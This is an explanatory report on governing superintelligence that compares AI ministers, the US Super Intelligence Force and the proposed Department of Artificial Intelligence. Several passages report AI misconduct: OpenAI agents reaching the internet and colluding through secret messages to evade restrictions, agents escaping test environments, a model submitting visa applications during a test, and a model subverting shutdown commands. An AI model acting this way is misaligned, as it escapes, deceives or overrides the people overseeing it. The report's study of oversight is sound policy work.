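# Could a ministry for AI govern superintelligence? National ministries and international bodies compared

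## What a ministry for AI is and what it would have to coordinate

A ministry for artificial intelligence (AI) is a government department responsible for AI, and its head sits in the cabinet. In the United States, a ministry is called a department and its head a secretary. Some governments already have an AI minister, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Other proposals would give the work to an international body. Companies in a few countries are trying to build AI far more capable than any person. Both kinds of proposal address who should oversee these companies and with what powers.

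These companies may end up building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) treats it as the highest of several levels of AI capability. The lower levels are general-purpose systems that perform as well as an average person, and then as well as an expert in most fields. Next comes full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly all human intellectual work on its own at or beyond expert level. Superintelligence outperforms human experts collectively. At a minimum, Aguirre describes it as many AGIs, each much better than the top human expert, working together at a hundred times human speed. He adds that these levels are points on a continuum, which makes it hard to define a legal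 threshold.

Legal and official usage differs from this. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their US bill, sets a lower threshold, including systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In US federal documents since then, "Super Intelligence" can refer to ordinary AI such as a spam filter.

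A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI systems of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are examples. Which developers qualify changes as the technology advances, and lawmakers who want a fixed number have often used compute, the chips and processing power that go into training or running a system, measured in operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. He estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds nonstop, they would need around a billion years to match such a training run. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including some whose systems are far less capable than the leading ones.

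### Why the matter is pressing

Much of the case for urgency rests on the pace of AI research in 2026. The closest outside look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research.

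The number is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are less common in real research. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how the team arrived at the 80%.

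If the doubling is real, the effect on researchers' labour must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double, and Cotra assumes two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, so the multiple needed today is higher, perhaps ten. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but it is close to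 the gain of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report from the company's internal models.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company crosses if it observes AI doubling the pace of progress, or expects it to. Cotra judged on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it. Four days later, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

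The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a new forecast the same week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to full AGI, which is one rung below superintelligence on Aguirre's ladder.

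METR's estimate was the largest influence on this forecast, so the two assessments are not independent, and both rely on data from one company. The forecasters' record is another reason for some caution. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, although some of the proposed institutions would exist to do that. Still, a government that doubts the central date has to allow for the time it takes to set up a new ministry. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States took about nine months to get from President Bush's proposal for a Department of Homeland Security to the department's first day of operation, even in a national emergency and with Congress largely willing.

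Politicians draw different conclusions from the urgency. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes calls from both industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development. But Congress has done little so far, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), and Trump has resisted greater oversight even while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for it. His administration's priority is to stay ahead of other countries.

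### Institutions and their legal powers

Six legal powers matter for governing AI. A body may advise, demand information, license (that is, require its approval before a developer trains or releases a system), order a stop, own AI projects, or sign treaties. National laws vary, but the powers usually fall like this:

| | Advise | Demand information | License | Order a stop | Own | Sign treaties |
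|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Yes | If a statute allows | If a statute allows | If a statute allows | Yes, with public money | For the state, with special authority |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes, within its country | Yes, within its country | Yes, subject to the courts | Rarely | No, but it can make working arrangements with foreign regulators |
| Task force | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
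| Inspection body | Yes | From states that have agreed | No | No; it reports breaches | No | Inspection agreements with states |
| Joint project | Not its purpose | From its members | No | Its own work only | Yes | Within its founding treaty |

A ministry's strength is political, because its minister takes part in the government's decisions on budgets and bills and answers for the results. But the office alone gives a minister no power over companies, so a minister who wants to see a developer's test results needs a statute that obliges the developer to hand them over. A regulator, a public body that sets and enforces rules for an industry, has such a statute from the start and often works with some independence from ministers. A regulator can also be part of a ministry, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, is part of the Department of Transportation.

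A task force is a group of officials who coordinate or advise, usually with no legal powers or budget of their own. Trump announced one, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Such officials keep the powers of their own agencies, so a task force with no legal powers may still influence how its members use theirs. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can order companies to produce documents.

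The remaining two institutions are international. An inspection body checks whether states or companies keep to an agreement and does not develop the technology itself. The standard example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors go where states have agreed to admit them. In a joint project, several states develop or own something together, as European governments do with the particle physics laboratory CERN. A joint project controls its own machines and staff but has no authority over rivals outside it.

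An AI minister would need a document granting "full powers" for the occasion to sign a treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign for a country by virtue of office. In the United States, the president then needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify the treaty.

People who call for a "global ministry" for AI can mean a body that binds states or one that commands developers directly. The first would send its decisions to governments in Washington or Beijing, and the second would send them straight to companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The International Civil Aviation Organization is roughly the first kind. It adopts safety standards, which national governments write into their own law, and it has no power to ground an airline. The European Commission acts as the second kind for many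 new medicines. It grants the manufacturer a single authorisation that holds in every European Union country, and can suspend or withdraw it. Member states had to give up some of their authority to make this possible, and they still supply most of the inspectors and courts the system relies on.

### Five tasks

Any body that governs superintelligence has to learn what developers are doing. This is routine in medicine, where a drug company that hears of a serious and unexpected side effect from a medicine on sale in the United States has 15 days to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). With AI, the systems that matter most may be ones the developer has not released, and the developer's own account may not be enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied on a private version of the company's August report, which Anthropic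 chose to share. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Someone must also be able to permit or stop the work. An airliner's design must be certified before it can carry passengers, and in March 2019, after two crashes, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. For AI, the difficulty is deciding when to require approval. Officials could require it before training, before a company uses a model internally, or before public release. Approval before release is the most familiar option, but by then a company may have spent months using the model to build the next one. METR was trying to measure that internal use.

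A government may want to own or direct AI development as well as regulate it. The FAA, for example, runs American air traffic control itself and employs most of the controllers, rather than licensing private companies to do the work. Public ownership of AI would let officials choose what to build, how fast to build it, and who may use it. A state can also direct development without owning it, for instance by paying a private developer for particular work and attaching conditions.

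Developers abroad are harder to regulate. FDA inspectors visit factories in India that make pills for American patients, and the agency can block imports from a plant that fails. This works because the factory wants to sell in America, but a dangerous AI system could do harm in a country where its developer has no customers or offices. Know-how can also leave the country. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Aguirre thinks hardware offers a means of control, since only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

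Finally, somebody has to keep the governing body itself accountable. Congressional investigators of the 737 MAX found that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and had overseen them poorly, and Congress tightened the law in 2020. The general danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. With AI, the regulator could also become too powerful. Aguirre warns that a few giant companies could absorb so much of society's activity that they either take over governments or fall under their control, and in the second case the officials who command superintelligence would hold more power than any regulator has had before. Courts, legislatures and independent auditors usually check a national body, but an international one would answer mainly to its member states, some of which may have no such checks at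 home.

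## What today's AI ministers and task forces can do

Governments have mostly appointed AI ministers to promote the technology. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) did so in 2017, Canada and Kazakhstan followed in 2025, and Britain raised the job to cabinet level in July 2026. The United States has no AI minister, although most frontier developers are headquartered there. President Trump has instead set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has no legal powers of its own and depends largely on what companies agree to give it.

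### AI ministers in four countries

Omar Sultan Al Olama has been the UAE's AI minister since 2017. He is a minister of state, a rank that carries a seat in the cabinet but usually no ministry. According to Ekantipur's *यी हुन् एआई मन्त्री बनाउने देश* (2026), a Nepali overview of countries with AI ministers, he is carrying out a national AI strategy for 2031, has required every ministry to appoint a chief AI officer, and leads a programme to train 100,000 programmers. This work is about using AI in government and business, while other people make the country's largest decisions on developing it. Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate, set up its own council for AI policy and investment in 2024 and is building a huge data-centre campus with American partners. The campus needs American chips, so its growth depends on US export licences.

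Prime Minister Mark Carney made Evan Solomon Canada's first minister of AI and digital innovation in May 2025. Carney wrote one letter for the whole government instead of the usual separate letter setting out each minister's duties. Butalid, a co-founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes a passage on AI from the letter, which is about training and careers. Solomon works through the existing industry department, whose programmes include a Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years. According to Ekantipur, his priorities are building data centres in Canada and keeping skilled researchers from moving abroad.

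Solomon also took office without an AI statute to enforce. A bill to regulate high-impact AI systems had lapsed in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau's government prorogued Parliament. According to Butalid, Canada already had a directive on automated decision-making for federal departments, a design standard, cybersecurity guidance and a national research strategy. None of these requires a developer to show the minister a model. Solomon has been drafting rules on how private companies use AI and handle data, but they would mostly concern businesses that deploy AI. Canada has model developers, such as Cohere in Toronto, but none at the frontier.

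Kazakhstan has gone furthest in building a ministry. In September 2025 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev created a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development under Zhaslan Madiyev, with its own staff and budget. A general AI law, in place since November 2025, bans some uses, such as manipulating people, and requires labels on AI-generated content. Much of Madiyev's work is still promotion. Ekantipur describes plans for the largest supercomputing centre in Central Asia and for fully digital public services. No company in Kazakhstan trains frontier models, and a foreign developer that left over the country's rules would lose a market of only about 20 million people.

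Albania's "AI minister", Diella, is a software system that Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced in 2025 to monitor public tenders for corruption and answer citizens' questions. It has no role in overseeing AI companies. The opposition called it a "propaganda fantasy" and threatened to go to court.

Of the four countries with human ministers, only Britain has a leading frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a cabinet-level AI post to Kanishka Narayan, who had been the junior minister for AI and online safety under Keir Starmer. Narayan is in charge of the country's AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, where government researchers test advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

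The institute gives Narayan technical staff who have examined frontier models themselves, which the other three ministers lack. The British government launched it in 2023 with an initial £100 million, but gave it no legal right to demand models. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By the following spring, most had not done so. Access later improved, and in late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the public could use them. The voluntary approach worked, but it took about a year, and the companies decided when testing would start.

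If the institute's researchers found a dangerous ability in a new model, Narayan could warn the company, other governments and the public, but even with a seat in cabinet he would probably need new legislation to order a delay. The seat does put him in a better position to ask for it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and a cabinet minister can press colleagues for time in Parliament and for the institute's budget. Narayan has said that countries have very little time left to decide whether they will shape AI or be shaped by it. He has also said that AI can help to reindustrialise Britain, so he is responsible for finding faults in frontier models while also wanting the investment that their developers bring.

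Spending on AI is hard to compare between these countries because much of it comes from other departments' budgets. The table therefore gives the resources most closely tied to each post and includes the US task force for comparison.

| | Legal footing | Money and staff | Power over developers | Frontier developer at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE minister of state (2017) | Cabinet post, usually without a ministry | An office, with other ministries' AI officers | None over training or release | No |
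| Canadian minister (2025) | Cabinet post, no AI statute on taking office | Industry department; C$50 million over five years for a safety institute | None over training or release | No |
| Kazakh ministry (2025) | Full ministry and a general AI law | Its own | Rules on certain uses and on labels | No |
| British minister (2026) | Cabinet-level post | AI Security Institute, which began with £100 million | Tests by agreement with developers | Google DeepMind, under an American parent |
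| US Super Intelligence Force (2026) | The president's decision, no statute | None of its own | None of its own; members keep their agencies' powers | Most of them |

### How the Super Intelligence Force came about

The Trump administration had been negotiating for early access to models for months before the task force existed. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, would assess the models' capabilities and security before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements with the centre's predecessor in 2024.

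On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order encouraging developers of advanced AI to give the government 30 days with a model before release. He wanted certain operators of critical infrastructure to have the same access, so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could use the model to find them. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

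Two months later, on 4 August, officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to settle how the government would review frontier models before launch. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that the administration had no plans to publish the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes discontent among smaller AI labs. Companies outside the talks cannot easily prepare for a review whose terms they have not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether the participating companies are following those terms.

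Trump's renaming order of 29 September added no duties for companies, but its definition of "Super Intelligence" matters for the task force that followed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traces the definition to an existing section of the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people have set. A body with "Super Intelligence" in its name therefore has no official threshold for which systems or developers to watch. Within two months, agencies had mostly adopted the new term, though Giella found State Department and Energy Department web pages that used both the old and new terms. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep using the old one.

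According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress. The deadline was 28 November, and it is unclear whether he met it. On 6 December Giella still gave the September wording as the definition. A few days earlier, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had predicted that Congress would reserve the term for frontier language models at or near real superintelligence. A narrow definition like that would be more useful in a law, since legislators have to specify which developers a duty applies to.

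In the same week as the order, the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at a White House summit. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk as signatories. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord has no penalties or timeline, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Its main demand, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), is that companies keep rigorous internal controls so that their systems work as planned, and that they find and fix problems quickly.

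Microsoft had agreed in May to share early models with the government, so its refusal probably doesn't reflect hostility to all oversight. Both Microsoft and Amazon had also signed voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House in July 2023. Whatever their reasons this time, they could refuse without legal penalty. Their refusal leaves a significant gap because the two companies run many of the data centres where other developers train and operate their models.

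Trump named the task force's leaders on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The wider membership includes the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, and to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

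A few days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described a more regulatory purpose. Asked in Athens about AI laboratories that might threaten humanity, he said the group would examine possible regulation and safeguards, as Prokerala's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026) reports. He added that officials had to understand the benefits and dangers before deciding what part regulation should play.

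The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, in which the members must settle how the government should handle the technology. They commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last subject is the most relevant to superintelligence because it concerns whether developers can keep control of their own systems. According to a White House account, the members discussed no new laws or rules.

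They also divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a group on the accord. Michael is building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems. The force's first case, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, had shown why officials wanted such a system. That week the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but they had no legal penalty of their own to back up the warning.

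### What the force can obtain from companies

The most concrete result since October has come from the Justice Department. In November it created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The group is also the department's main link to Clayton's force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance for prosecutors judging whether a company that develops or uses AI has made a serious effort to obey the law. The department issued the guidance with its own task force, which Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss co-chairs, although Giella credits it to Clayton's force.

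The guidance gives executives a practical reason to follow the voluntary accord, since ignoring it might hurt them when a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. The nine-page memo cites the accord, and prosecutors may ask a company what its AI systems have permission to do, which tools it uses to track risks, and how its managers learn of incidents. If the company detected a problem early and reported it, prosecutors can count that in its favour, even though its precautions failed. Merely telling an AI to "follow the law" does not earn a company the same credit.

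This helps only where someone may already have broken a law. Smalley notes that the guidance creates "no new legal obligations" and that the department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make the company criminally liable. Prosecutors look for people who took part in wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. Training a model that could become uncontrollable is not a federal crime, so prosecutors have no basis for charging a developer that does so openly and carefully.

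As FTC chairman, Ferguson has opened an investigation into AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Its targets are OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit that assessed AI research at Anthropic. In early October Stan expected formal demands within weeks. Companies cannot simply decline these demands, so the investigation may produce more than Michael's reporting system does. It could also make companies more reluctant to use that system. An engineer who discovers that a model has broken out of a test has good reason to tell the government quickly, but the company's lawyers will know that Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, is already investigating such incidents.

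American aviation has dealt with this problem by separating reports from punishment. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report safety incidents confidentially to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The Justice Department's promise of credit for self-reporting gives AI companies weaker protection because prosecutors keep their discretion. The investigation of METR could also discourage outside evaluations. Evaluators get into frontier companies by invitation, and both sides may hesitate if their work together can become evidence.

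There is a reasonable case for using a task force. Trump named its leaders five days after his order, and they had a charter eleven days later, whereas a new department would first need a law and then months to set up. The members can also use existing powers. The Pentagon can put conditions in its contracts, and the president can threaten stricter measures if companies do not cooperate. Companies also have their own reason to cooperate, because government testers with access to classified information may find dangers that a developer's staff would miss. The early-access agreements show that these incentives have some effect.

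Officials are limited to requesting terms that companies will accept. The access period was cut from 90 days to 30 for reasons that are not public, and even the shorter period is only a request. It is also tied to a model's release, so officials would still miss most of the model's internal use, which METR was trying to measure at Anthropic.

A president can sometimes turn requests into duties without waiting for Congress, if an older statute allows it. In October 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The episode suggests that the present force could ask Trump for compulsory reporting in its February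 recommendations, but that a duty created by executive order may last only until the next president takes office.

Stopping a developer would be harder than getting information from it. Suppose a company told Michael's office that an internal model had copied itself to outside computers. Clayton could ask the company to shut the model down and ask intelligence agencies to trace the copies. If the company refused to suspend its research, he would have to persuade another agency to act under a law written for something else, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would instead create a department for the purpose.

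## The proposed US Department of Artificial Intelligence

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and would pause work on other advanced AI while the government sets up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and writes safety rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

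The sponsors base their case largely on that summer's incidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release, Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems. In one case, which became public in July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. All three companies had also promised to stop or pause development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and the bill would make this a legal duty.

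### What the bill bans and what it pauses

The ban covers two kinds of system. The first, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, is any system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Sanders and Casar's summary, written before they introduced the bill, defined this kind more broadly, as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second kind is any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

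Today's leading models probably meet the early definition, because it does not specify which humans to compare them with, and chatbots already write, translate, program and answer legal questions at least as well as an average adult. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, a statement prosecutors could have used as evidence if the bill had been law.

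The revised definition leaves more room for argument about which people and tasks to use for comparison. Astra may still beat an average adult at most tasks done on a computer, but a comparison with the best expert in each field would bring the definition close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The choice of tasks also matters because exam questions favour AI more than months-long projects with no clear right answer. The department could settle these questions by publishing a standard test, but until then prosecutors and judges would have to apply the definition without one.

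Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Evaluators would have to infer this from separate skills, such as hacking, designing weapons, manipulating people and copying itself to other computers. They would also have to decide how much access to assume, because a model confined to one laboratory can do less harm than the same model with a bank account and thousands of copies running online.

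Casar has also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Based on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, however, Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The libertarian magazine Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). The OpenAI incident supports this, since the sponsors describe agents sending secret messages to get around restrictions. The objection is serious if one such trait is enough for a ban, but current models could stay in use if it only leads to closer inspection.

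An unclear definition is a bigger problem in a criminal law than in a safety standard. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because people could not tell which crimes it covered. In response, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues, according to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that proof that a system is superintelligent may come too late, and that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries take expert interpretation. Federal drug law, for example, also bans chemicals "substantially similar" to a banned drug if they are meant for people to consume, and courts have generally upheld this. But chemists can compare a new molecule with the banned one, while no one has yet identified a superintelligent system to use for comparison.

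The pause is defined much more clearly, applying to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold and the same level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level, so the pause would affect every company at the frontier and a good number behind it. Casar stresses that it would not stop all AI, and says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

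A fixed compute threshold would become less effective the longer the pause lasted. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10²⁴, and stay well below the threshold. AI that speeds up research would shorten the halving time. The department would need authority to lower the threshold or to add a test based on what a system can do.

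A system that officials classed as advanced could receive approval once the pause ended, but the department would supervise the destruction of any system they classed as superintelligent.

### How the department would control developers

Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, confirms that the version of the bill introduced on 23 September keeps the department at cabinet level. A secretary confirmed by the Senate would run it, and the president could dismiss the secretary at any time.

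Once the pause ended, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A national bank likewise needs a federal charter to open, and supervisors can examine it for as long as it holds one. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign Trump's voluntary accord, but the charter requirement could also apply to them because both sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services.

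A company with a charter would submit a plan to the department before developing a new system. Officials could ask how much compute the company intended to use, what abilities it expected and how it would contain the model during training. The department would monitor the system for dangerous capabilities throughout its life, and the company would need final approval before releasing it to the public.

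Monitoring during development would cover the internal use that the present early-access agreements mostly miss. But the approval Roll Call describes applies to public deployment, so a company could still use an unreleased model to help build the next one unless its charter or the department's rules forbade this. The department would also need its own access to the company's records. If it had relied on the company's reports, it would have learned of the OpenAI agents no sooner than OpenAI did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and the department could do the same at the few companies that train frontier models.

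If the monitors found a dangerous capability, the department would supervise its removal. The sponsors' examples are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. In practice, a developer would retrain the model to refuse such actions or try to erase the knowledge behind them, and officials would then test it again. Current methods are not very dependable, and researchers have often recovered supposedly erased knowledge with a little further training. Some dangerous skills are also hard to separate from useful ones. A model that can find and repair software flaws, for example, can usually exploit them too. The department might have to accept a model that keeps such a skill, and it would then need good evidence that the model reliably refuses to misuse it.

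Destroying a banned system would mean deleting its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, along with every backup. The Federal Trade Commission set a modest precedent in 2021 when it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A sworn statement would hardly be enough for superintelligence. Inspectors would have to trace copies through data centres that other companies own, and they could not recall weights that a thief had taken or the developer had published. The developer's staff would still know how to train the system again, so the department would have to keep watching large purchases and uses of compute.

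An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. It could help define superintelligence and judge whether a capability was really gone. The sponsors' summary does not give the board a veto, so its influence would depend on how seriously the secretary took its advice. In 2021, for example, the Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although none of the eleven outside experts on its advisory committee had found the main evidence sufficient. Three of them resigned in protest, but the approval stood. Independent members may also be difficult to find, because many leading experts work for frontier developers or hold their shares.

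People who violate or try to get around the bans and pauses could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that do so, a punishment known as the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties with existing ones for unlawful work on nuclear weapons. Twenty years is the federal maximum for helping a foreign terrorist group's nuclear weapons programme, although anyone who makes an atomic weapon in the United States without authority faces at least 25 years.

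The prospect of prison might deter an executive who would treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Dissolution is harder to use. In 2002 a criminal conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 American staff. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained. Prosecutors have since been wary of destroying large companies. The threat of prison or dissolution could also discourage a company from reporting that its own model exceeds the legal limit, because the report would be evidence of a possible crime. The department would probably need smaller penalties for ordinary breaches, and some protection for developers who report their own violations and stop work at once.

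### How long the pause could last

The pause would begin immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. No US agency has started in quite this position, but three earlier ones give some idea of how long this might take.

| Agency | Law or plan | Opened | Main early rules | Time from law or plan to rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | July 1970 | December 1970 | National air quality standards, April 1971 | About 10 months |
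| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | October 1974 | January 1975 | Taken over from its predecessor | About 3 months |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | July 2011 | Mortgage lending rules, January 2013 | About 30 months |

The NRC was quick because it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff and existing rules. An AI department would have much less to take over. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could supply people who test models, but it has no binding rules to pass on. A firm deadline can also help a new agency act quickly. In December 1970 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency 120 days to set national air standards, and the agency met the deadline, though it too had taken over thousands of staff and years of research on pollution.

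The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may be the closest match to the proposed department, since it had to recruit many of its staff, write complicated rules for a powerful industry and survive political opposition. Its mortgage rules took effect a year after it issued them. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and defend the final version in court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average.

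An AI department would need perhaps one to three years to open and issue its first rules. The lower end assumes a firm deadline, emergency hiring powers and borrowed staff. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the department would issue its first rules at the end of that year if it moved as fast as the Environmental Protection Agency did, or in the second half of 2029 if it moved at the pace of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

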